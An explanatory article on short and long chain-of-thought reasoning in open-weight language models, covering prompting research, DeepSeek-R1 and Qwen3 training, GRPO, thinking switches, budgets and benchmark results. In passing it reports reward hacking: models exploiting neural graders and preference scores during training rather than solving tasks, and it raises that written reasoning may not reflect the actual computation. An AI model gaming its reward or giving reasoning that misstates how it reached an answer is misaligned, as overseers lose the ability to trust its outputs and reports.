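# Short and long chain-of-thought reasoning in open-weight language models

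## Short and long chains of thought

A chain of thought is text in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. A short chain of thought proceeds directly through the steps with little checking or backtracking, usually in tens to hundreds of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). In a long chain of thought, which often runs to thousands of tokens, the model tries approaches, checks results and corrects errors. Many current models can produce either on request, but the long version takes more time and money per answer. Long chains have come with large gains on hard mathematics problems, though researchers disagree about why, and about how much of the extra text is useful.

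### Why written steps help at all

A language model writes one token at a time, picking a likely next token based on all the text so far. Its own output counts the same as the user's text. The explainer *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?* points out that a model that writes more before answering is therefore in effect lengthening its own prompt. For example, once a model has written that there are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100, it can use that number when picking every later token. The text serves as working memory, which a model that has to answer immediately can't use to store intermediate results.

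The idea of chain-of-thought reasoning is a little older than its name. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces it to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations, mostly for tasks involving computer programs. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues made an early measurement of how much such steps help in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) on school maths problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full written solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

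They also noticed that models of that time had "no mechanism to correct their own errors", so a solution that went wrong rarely recovered. Writing out steps let a model record its results, but nothing made it reread them.

### From a prompt to a trained behaviour

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompt alone could get a model to write out its reasoning steps. The prompt placed eight worked examples before each question, a technique called few-shot prompting. An ordinary example might ask how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, then give only the answer, 11. Wei and colleagues added the working: 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then produced similar working for new questions. The score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9%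 to 56.9% on a test of school maths problems, with no change to its weights.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps helped only because they gave the model more tokens to compute with, or only because they helped it recall relevant knowledge. For the first test, they had LaMDA, a smaller Google model, write a row of dots in place of the steps. For the second, they had it write the steps after the answer. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems with ordinary prompting, 14.3% with a chain of thought, 6.4% with the dots, and 6.1% with the steps after the answer. So the content of the steps mattered, and it had to come before the answer. This counts against the idea that any extra text will do, but it is a result from one weak model on one set of problems and isn't direct evidence about chains a hundred times longer.

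Most models under about 10 billion parameters did worse with a chain of thought than without one, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. On problems that need a single step, the gain was tiny or negative. PaLM, for example, scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the worked examples. They added the sentence “Let's think step by step” after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the answer. The score of an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same school problems. Worked examples still did somewhat better, and the added sentence brought no improvement on commonsense questions. But the same sentence worked for arithmetic, letter puzzles and date questions, which Kojima and colleagues took as a hint that these models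 had broad abilities nobody had yet used.

Both methods yield short chains, in which the model writes a few steps in the style of a textbook solution and stops. Long chains came with a change in training. In September 2024 OpenAI announced its model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) described how reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, had taught the model to recognise its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74%, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the length of the chains.

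Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that rewarding correct final answers, without constraining the reasoning before them, was enough to make a model's responses grow to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. These responses included checks and second attempts, which provided something like the missing mechanism for correcting errors. After this training, the model reasoned step by step without being asked to.

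These systems are called reasoning models. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) advises against taking the term literally, because it means a model that writes out an intermediate trace before its answer and doesn't imply that the model reasons as people do. He writes that by July 2026 these models had become a standard part of new releases, often with several settings for the amount of reasoning.

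### One question, three replies

Here are three ways a model might reply to the question "How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" The examples are invented, and the last is much shorter than most real replies of its kind.

A bare answer:

> 47

A short chain of thought:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 up to 100. The 6 multiples of 15 belong to both groups. So the count is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

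A long chain of thought:

> 100 / 3 is 33.3, so there are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100. There are 20 multiples of 5, and 33 + 20 = 53. Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, so 53 counts it twice. The same goes for 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. That is 6 too many, and 53 − 6 = 47. I'll check this another way. From 1 to 15, the numbers that qualify are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, so there are 7 of them. The pattern repeats every 15 numbers, and there are 6 full blocks up to 90, which gives 42. After that come 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100, which adds 5 more, and 42 + 5 = 47. Both counts agree. The answer is 47.

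The bare answer takes a token or two, the short chain around fifty and the long one perhaps two hundred. All three would get the same mark on a test that grades only the final number. If the short chain had forgotten the multiples of 15, it would have ended at 53. The long chain did forget them, but it corrected the mistake. Its second check didn't change the answer, and only added tokens for a reader who wanted just the number. Much of the dispute over long reasoning is about how often real chains correct errors and how often they run checks that change nothing.

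Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) define the distinction more formally in *Towards Reasoning Era*. They treat a chain as a series of logical steps, n₁ to nₖ. In a short chain, k stays under a small bound, each step leads only to the next, and no step occurs twice. In a long chain, the bound is far higher, one step may branch into several that the model explores, and the model may return to an earlier step, so that nᵢ = nⱼ for some i < j. In the example, the word "wait" marks a return, and the count by blocks of 15 is a branch.

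By this definition, length is only part of what makes a chain long. A 3,000-token derivation that went straight to its conclusion would have the depth of a long chain but none of the exploring or revisiting. Most experiments count tokens because they are easy to count, so a result about length may not support a claim about checking and correcting.

### What switching off the thinking leaves in place

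The three replies represent three conditions: no written steps, a short chain and a long chain. People often fail to distinguish them.

The experiments of 2022 compared no steps with a short chain. For today's models, the comparison that matters is mostly between a short chain and a long one. Hybrid models have made this comparison easy to run because one set of weights offers both modes. In Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, a flag in the prompt switches between thinking and non-thinking modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought in a marked block before it answers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that non-thinking mode keeps this block but leaves it empty.

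A model with an empty thinking block can still write steps in its answer, and on a maths problem it may well write out 33 + 20 − 6 there. “Thinking off” therefore means a short chain, unless something else prevents written steps, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter. If a model does nearly as well with thinking off, that isn't evidence that written steps are useless, because it may still have written plenty of them. The gains Wei and colleagues found from a few lines of working also don't show that a few thousand tokens would be better still.

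Both modes are still in use, and they can differ in more than accuracy. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) compares how 40 open models, including Qwen3 and its successors Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, interpret “some” and “or” with thinking on and off. For models that have no switch, thinking is turned off by forcing an empty thinking block. People tend to hear “some” as “some but not all”, and “A or B” as “not both”. In 30 of the 40 models, thinking made these narrower readings less common for at least one of the two words.

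### Open weights and the tests

All of these are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. OpenAI showed o1 users only a model-written summary of the model's raw chains, whereas DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and of several smaller models it had trained to imitate R1's outputs. With the weights, an experimenter can read a whole chain, cut it off halfway, edit a step, or train the model further and see what changes. This access makes open-weight models very useful for studying what long chains do, even if the strongest closed models score higher.

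Most of the experiments use a handful of tests:

- GSM8K, the set of school problems in the results above, comes from Cobbe and colleagues. It has about 8,500 word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder competition problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved 4,500 test problems from the older MATH collection into their training data and kept these 500 for evaluation.
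- AIME is an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, on the way to the national olympiad. It has 15 problems, each with a number as its answer, so small differences in score mean little.
- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein and Bowman (2023), in *GPQA*, report that experts in the relevant field got 65% right, and skilled outsiders with web access 34%. Many studies use only GPQA Diamond, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes as the hardest 198 questions, with four choices each, so that guessing scores 25%.
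- LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of programming contest problems. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, attach a release date to each one, so that a tester can pick problems newer than a model's training data. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests.

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. The tests differ greatly in how much room they leave for improvement. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that the best models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that these tests no longer distinguished between them. If a short chain already gets nearly every answer right, a long one can improve little on it, so a tie on GSM8K is weak evidence of how the two would compare on AIME.

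### The question and four views of it

What does the difference between the two modes show about reasoning in these models? Researchers have not settled it. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports as the dominant belief that long chains succeed through reflection, verification and revision, and then lists work in which very wordy chains add redundancy and lower performance. Chen and colleagues cite studies that find no clear relation between length and accuracy at all, and others which suggest that the ability is there from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and only needs activating. Four views cover most of the ground:

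1. Longer reasoning is better reasoning, because extra steps let a model work out and correct what a short chain would get wrong.
2. Most of the extra length is waste, because the model usually has its answer early and spends the remaining tokens repeating or rechecking it.
3. The written steps are not the reasoning, because the text need not report the computation that actually produced the answer.
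4. Long reasoning draws on ability the model already had, and the later training mainly makes that ability show up more reliably.

These claims are compatible, but they can't all be the whole truth. A model could benefit from long chains on olympiad problems and gain nothing from them on school arithmetic, and the steps could help it without accurately describing how it reached its answer. A long chain can use as many tokens as dozens of short ones, so the fair test may be to compare it with many short attempts that use the same total number of tokens, with the final answer chosen by vote.

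## How each mode is trained and switched on

Developers of open-weight models usually produce the long mode by rewarding a model for correct final answers. To add a short mode, they fine-tune the same model on replies with an empty thinking block or train a second model alongside it. DeepSeek has published its training methods for R1, and Alibaba's Qwen team has published its methods for Qwen3.

### R1-Zero's prompt and rewards

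DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero, the more experimental of the two, started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, so it could continue a text but had never learned to act as an assistant. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped this stage because they suspected human solutions would limit what the model tried, as they explain in the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. People writing out a solution tend to omit their checking and second thoughts.

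R1-Zero was given a prompt template a few lines long instead of examples. The template describes a conversation in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. The reasoning goes between one pair of markers and the answer between another, and the user's question comes last. The template contains no advice on how to reason, how long to reason, or whether to check anything.

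The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy on a maths problem, a program compared the final number in the answer box with the known solution. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on a set of test cases. The format score depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning that an automatic check decides whether an answer is right. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to grade the answers or the individual steps, because models in large training runs tend to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

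Raschka points out that the text between the markers had no effect on the reward, so a correct answer received the same reward whether the reasoning before it was muddled or clear.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

To turn rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

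Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, measured in standard deviations. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier question about how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

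| Answer | Final number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 46 | 0 | −0.58 |

The table leaves out the format reward. If all four answers follow the format, that reward adds the same amount to each, and subtracting the mean removes it.

With three right answers out of four, each right one would get only +0.58, and the wrong one would get −1.73. A rare success or a rare failure therefore moves the model a lot. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Problems that are far too easy or far too hard therefore waste computing time.

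The advantage then goes into a larger formula. Write ρᵢ for the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ)

minus a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The clip function keeps ρᵢ within a set range. Once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it likelier still brings no further gain in that update. This stops one lucky answer from changing the model too much. The penalty was also weak, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so over thousands of steps the model could end up far from where it began.

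Each answer has a single advantage that applies to every part of it. If the one correct answer in the table contains a second check that changed nothing, training reinforces that check as much as the step that found the result.

The standard alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is meant to be more precise. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues that this is especially hard for long chains, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. PPO also usually applies its drift penalty at every token, so the total penalty can grow with the length of the answer, which may keep answers short. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems with a smaller model, PPO did much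 worse than GRPO at PPO's usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage there was that it needed fewer computing resources and less tuning. There is a separate dispute over whether GRPO itself makes answers longer than necessary.

### What R1-Zero learned

At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its average pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, reported the same score for voting but 71.0% for a single attempt, so later work cites both 71.0% and 77.9% as R1-Zero's single-attempt score.

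Its responses grew steadily longer over the same period, though the reward had no term for length. Guo and colleagues report that its use of the word "wait" rose sharply at one point. In one example, an intermediate version was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait", announced an "aha moment" and started over from the original equation.

For the first 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the cap, and both accuracy and length jumped. The old cap had probably been cutting off chains that would have reached a correct answer, so they earned no reward. Answers therefore grew longer partly because the model learned to write more and partly because DeepSeek raised the cap.

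R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate during reinforcement learning, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, had already been trained on many. According to the supplement, the pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include those answers.

### What R1 added

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its training had covered little besides problems with checkable answers. R1 started again from the same base model and went through four stages:

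1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand long chains in a more conversational style, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data.
2. Reinforcement learning as in R1-Zero, with an added reward for the share of words in the chain that are in the right language.
3. More fine-tuning, on a mix of reasoning data and ordinary material such as writing. For this stage DeepSeek used rejection sampling, which means having a model write many answers and keeping only the good ones.
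4. A second round of reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for reasoning problems and neural networks that score helpfulness and harmlessness for everything else.

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In this table, IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers its replies to those of another model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
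|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 ended up less than two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and behind it on GPQA Diamond. The additional training stages mainly made R1 a better assistant. Training on a few thousand tidy chains of thought can make a strong reasoner worse. After the first stage, R1 scored almost 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and most of that gap closed only after reinforcement learning.

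Another difference from R1-Zero is that R1's training put some pressure on what the thinking block contains. The language reward applied to the chain itself, and a network scored both the chain and the answer for harmlessness. DeepSeek found that the language reward lowered performance slightly, but kept it because people preferred the result. It used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when they were used for longer.

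In 2022, worked examples in the prompt got models to write short chains of thought. With R1, such examples consistently made results worse, and DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem without them.

### Four stages for Qwen3

Getting long chains for hard questions and quick replies for easy ones still required two models. The Qwen team wanted one model to do both. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of training after pretraining. The first two build a reasoning model roughly as DeepSeek did, and the last two add the short mode.

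**Long-chain fine-tuning.** The team collected problems with checkable answers in maths, code, logic and science. It removed those that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could solve without writing any steps, because they would teach the model to guess. An earlier Qwen reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team dropped any that were wrong, repetitive or obviously guessed, or whose thinking didn't match the final summary. It kept this stage small so that the model would learn the general pattern of long reasoning here and the rest through reinforcement learning.

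**Reinforcement learning.** The team used GRPO on only 3,995 problems, all new to the model. They had to be as hard as possible but still within its reach, which makes sense given that a group of uniformly wrong answers teaches nothing. The AIME'24 score of the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps. (The name means 235 billion parameters in total, of which 22 billion are active for any one token.)

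**Fusion of the two modes.** The team then fine-tuned the reasoning model on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. The thinking examples were the model's own successful answers to problems from the first stage, included so that it would keep the abilities it already had. The non-thinking examples covered coding, maths, translation, creative writing, role-play and general questions, all with an empty thinking block.

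The last training stage, general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and keeping to a required format. One task was to obey the switch between the two modes.

Tencent followed a similar order for Hunyuan-A13B, an open model with "fast-thinking" and "slow-thinking" modes. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning and then GRPO on reasoning problems, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on everything else. But Tencent used 150,000 problems for the first round of reinforcement learning, almost 40 times as many as Qwen, and chose ones on which the fine-tuned model was unreliable. It left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions because a model can get them right by luck. Tencent raised the context limit from 24,000 to 32,000 tokens partway through and removed the drift penalty.

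Only Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B went through all four of Qwen's training stages. The six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned both modes by distillation, or training to imitate a stronger model. They first learned to reproduce the larger models' replies in both modes. Then each small model wrote its own replies, in one mode or the other, and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. On Qwen3-8B, this second step took about 1,800 hours of processor time and brought its AIME'24 score to 74.4%, compared with about 17,900 hours and 67.6% for reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

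Many of the experiments use the small Qwen3 models because they take little compute to run. These models learned to produce long chains of thought by imitating a teacher model, so a pattern in their reasoning may come from the teacher and may be weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a model of that size.

### The switch

A language model receives a conversation as one long text, and a chat template is the fixed layout that software uses to assemble it. Qwen3's template puts the same pieces in the same order for both modes:

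| Part of the text | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn | The question, optionally followed by `/think` | The question, followed by `/no_think` |
| Start of the model's turn | A marker that opens the thinking block | The same marker |
| Inside the block | A long chain of thought | Nothing |
| End of the block | A marker that closes it | The same marker |
| Rest of the model's turn | The answer | The answer |

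Thinking is the default, so a user can leave out `/think`. Both flags may appear several times in a longer conversation, and the model should follow the latest one. The Qwen team trained for this by inserting flags at random into its example dialogues.

A flag works only because the model has learned to respond to it, and the model sometimes fails to respond. On the Qwen team's own test of switching modes within a conversation, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the fusion stage and 98.9 after general reinforcement learning.

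*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes a firmer method. When a developer sets `enable_thinking=False`, the software writes the empty thinking block into the model's turn before the model generates anything. The model then has to continue from the end of that block. It saw many such texts in training, all of which went straight to the answer, so it does the same.

Both modes use the same network and differ only in a few tokens of context, which make one style of continuation much more likely than the other. Perhaps unsurprisingly, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that some thinking behaviour still appears in the non-thinking mode.

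### Cutting a chain short

Qwen3 lets users set a thinking budget, which limits the number of tokens in the thinking block. When the chain reaches the limit, the software stops the model and inserts a sentence as if the model had written it. The sentence mentions the user's limited time and continues, "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." The software then adds the marker that closes the block, and the model writes an answer based on its reasoning so far.

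The Qwen team says it never explicitly trained the model to answer from a partial thinking block. Its explanation is that the model learned to answer after full and empty blocks, so it can also handle partial ones. That's plausible, but the report doesn't establish that fusion is responsible, because it doesn't compare Qwen3 with a model that has only a thinking mode. Such a model might also answer when told that time is up, simply because it is good at continuing text.

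In the team's tests on maths, code and science, the largest model's scores rose smoothly with the budget. Researchers now routinely vary the limit. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models have to deal with a changing bomb, tested Qwen-3.8-Flash at three settings. The success rate was 20.4% with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

Some models need a limit on their reasoning to produce an answer at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B often failed to close the thinking block and kept reasoning until they filled their context window. Without a cap, their scores were close to zero. The Mellum2 team chose a cap of 32,000 tokens, which it calls arbitrary, because Qwen publishes no recommended budget for models of this size. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.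 The team suspects that the smallest ones had too little reinforcement learning on their own output. That would fit Qwen3's recipe, in which small models learn from a teacher, but nobody has tested this explanation for these models.

When reading results, it is easy to confuse a cap on the whole response with a thinking budget. A cap can cut a model off before it answers, and the test then counts the question as wrong, so a low score may show only that the model ran out of space. A thinking budget closes the thinking block and leaves room for an answer.

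### What fusion cost

Qwen3-32B was a reasoning model before it became a hybrid. These are its scores in thinking mode after each of the last three training stages. CounterFactQA is the Qwen team's internal test of whether a model notices that a question rests on a false premise.

| Test | After reinforcement learning | After fusion | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
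| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The model got slightly worse at the hardest maths and programming problems, but much better at following instructions and spotting false premises. The Qwen team guesses that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and says it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

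The 1.9-point drop on AIME is small, equal to about half a problem fewer solved in an average run through the 30 problems. The team used both of that year's exams and sampled each problem 64 times. It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from having two modes, because the fusion stage added the non-thinking mode and a lot of general material at the same time. To separate these effects, the team would have had to fine-tune a thinking-only model on equally broad data, and the report includes no such comparison.

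### Splitting the modes, and joining them again

On 21 July 2025, within three months of releasing Qwen3, the Qwen team announced that it would give up the hybrid mode. After discussion with the community, it would train Instruct and Thinking models separately to get the best possible quality, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. Qwen's documentation also attributes the change to users' input and further research. The blogger Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split "a reversal from Qwen 3 in April".

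Neither the new Instruct model nor the new Thinking model needs a switch. The Instruct model has no thinking block. The Thinking model's template always opens the block, so the model's output contains only the closing marker.

Both did much better than the hybrid they replaced. According to Qwen's model cards, the Thinking version scored 92.3 on AIME'25, against 81.5 for the April model in thinking mode, and the Instruct version scored 70.3, against 24.7 for the April model in non-thinking mode.

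These scores don't show that hybrids are bad, because other changes could have raised the Thinking model's score without the split. The model had another three months of development and, according to its model card, thinks for longer than its predecessor. Qwen let it write up to 81,920 tokens per problem, compared with 38,912 in the April test. The gain of almost 11 points is also far more than the 2.4 points that Qwen3-32B lost between becoming a reasoning model and its final release, though the two figures come from different models and different years of the exam.

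The Instruct model's score is more surprising because the model has no thinking mode, yet it caught up with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made long chains famous. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 70.0 on the same exam in the Qwen team's earlier comparison. A likely reason is that the Instruct model writes much of its working in the answer. Its model card recommends allowing 16,384 tokens for most queries, which is enough for a long chain, and the card's prompt for maths problems includes an instruction to reason step by step.

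DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction in August 2025, when it released DeepSeek-V3.1, a single model with both modes. It had previously kept V3 for chat and R1 for reasoning. The software selects the mode by starting the model's turn with a marker. The model thinks first if the marker opens a thinking block and answers directly if it closes one.

Qwen later returned to models with a thinking switch. *S1Arena-MM* (November 2026), a study of decisions that models can make with little or no thinking, includes 21 open models that handle images, audio or video. Thirteen of them have an official thinking mode, including five Qwen3.5 models, Qwen3.8-27B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Some models still come in separate versions, and the study runs both the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Omni. Developers do not seem to agree on whether one set of weights should have both modes.

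### Effort levels

An effort level is a third kind of control, alongside the on/off switch and the budget. The user picks a setting such as low or high, and the software writes it into the prompt. The model has learned to reason for roughly the length that matches the setting and then finish on its own, whereas a budget stops it from outside, possibly mid-reasoning.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, have three levels of reasoning effort, set by a line in the system message (the instructions that come before the user's first turn). By July 2026, each of the three sizes of the closed model GPT-5.6 had five or six settings, by Raschka's count. In the same month, Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, with 975 billion parameters. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) presents controllable thinking effort as a way to balance cost against performance,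 and says that coding tools and other agent software can set the level.

GRPO can train such levels fairly simply. As an invented example, suppose a model writes two correct answers to a question, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 5,000. If the reward depends only on correctness, neither answer has an advantage. If 0.05 is also subtracted for every 1,000 tokens, the rewards become 0.95 and 0.75 and the advantages become +1 and −1, so the model learns to prefer the shorter answer. A developer could make this penalty high when the prompt specifies low effort, and small or zero when it specifies high effort. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even a tiny penalty gives the same +1 and −1 when both answers are correct. On easy questions, a small penalty can therefore push the model towards short answers much more strongly than its size suggests.

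Additional controls make the meaning of "thinking off" less clear. *S1Arena-MM* had each model write a thought of up to 2,048 tokens without telling it of any limit, then cut the thought at various points, closed the thinking block and recorded the model's choice. A budget of zero leaves the block empty, as does turning thinking off. For Qwen3.5 the two prompts are identical, but Qwen3.8-27B's thinking prompt has an extra line that sets the effort, and Gemma 4's has a flag that signals thinking. Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and a Gemma variant called DiffusionGemma were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an emptied thinking block than in their non-thinking mode. Experiments that switch off thinking by emptying the block may therefore test a model that has been told to think and then prevented from doing so, and may overstate the benefit of thinking.

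## What the long mode gains and what it costs

Switching on thinking can more than triple a model's score on a hard maths exam. On many other tasks the score changes by a point or two, and on a few it falls. The model typically writes three to six times as many tokens whether or not its score improves.

### Gains by type of task

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for both modes of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the family. ZebraLogic, one of the tests, consists of logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. In Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the tested model's replies to difficult user requests with those of a reference model.

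| Test | Thinking | Non-thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | 81.5 | 24.7 | +56.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 80.3 | 37.7 | +42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 70.7 | 35.3 | +35.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.1 | 62.9 | +8.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | 92.7 | 89.2 | +3.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 83.2 | +0.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 95.6 | 96.1 | −0.5 |

Some of the differences are small because a model that already scores 96 can't gain much. In a similar case from *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B matched the reference exactly on 96.1% of 2,417 examples without thinking and on 97.6% with it. That is almost 40% fewer errors, but the researchers left thinking off in their main experiments because the gain didn't justify the extra computing and delay.

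Room for improvement only partly explains how much thinking helps. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the non-thinking mode scored almost 17 points below the maximum, but thinking added only 0.2 points. A fairer comparison is the share of wrong answers that thinking removed, which was 75% on AIME'25, 68% on ZebraLogic and 55% on LiveCodeBench, but 32% on MMLU-Redux, 22% on GPQA Diamond and about 1% on IFEval.

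The gap on AIME also depends on how good the non-thinking mode is. Qwen's later Instruct model scored 70.3, and the gap measured against that score would have been only about 11 points.

### Why multi-step problems gain the most

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each of which relies on the one before, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model also checks its steps and repairs four errors out of five, it gets each step right 99% of the time, and its chance of getting all 20 right rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. On a one-step problem, the same checking would only raise its chance from 95% to 99%.

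These numbers are invented, and real errors are neither independent nor equally easy to spot. But the example shows why a modest improvement per step can produce a large gain on an olympiad problem and almost none on a simple question. In grid puzzles, a wrong guess early on also spoils everything after it. In a long chain the model can go back and try another guess, which it can't do in a short one.

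A model also needs something to check its work against. It can substitute a solution back into an equation, trace a program on a sample input, or compare a finished grid with the clues. Checking helps little with a fact the model never learned, which may be why the long mode raises scores less on GPQA Diamond, which mixes specialist knowledge with calculation, than on AIME. IFEval's rules, such as a word limit, apply to the final answer, which the model writes after the thinking block.

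Multi-step tasks needn't be mathematical. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to find the record at a given position in a long text, or count the records that belonged to a category. These are the percentages of correct answers on 300 inputs per task:

| Task | Model | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the kth record | Qwen | 13.0 | 97.7 |
| Find the kth record | Gemma | 26.3 | 78.0 |
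| Count a category | Qwen | 32.3 | 96.0 |
| Count a category | Gemma | 30.3 | 61.7 |

Switching to the long mode raised Qwen's scores on both tasks by more than it raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on AIME, even though the two tasks require only patience and basic skills. In a thinking block, a model can write out a running count to find the 37th record, for example, instead of having to locate it in one step. The two modes also had different instructions and token budgets, so the switch alone may not account for the whole gap.

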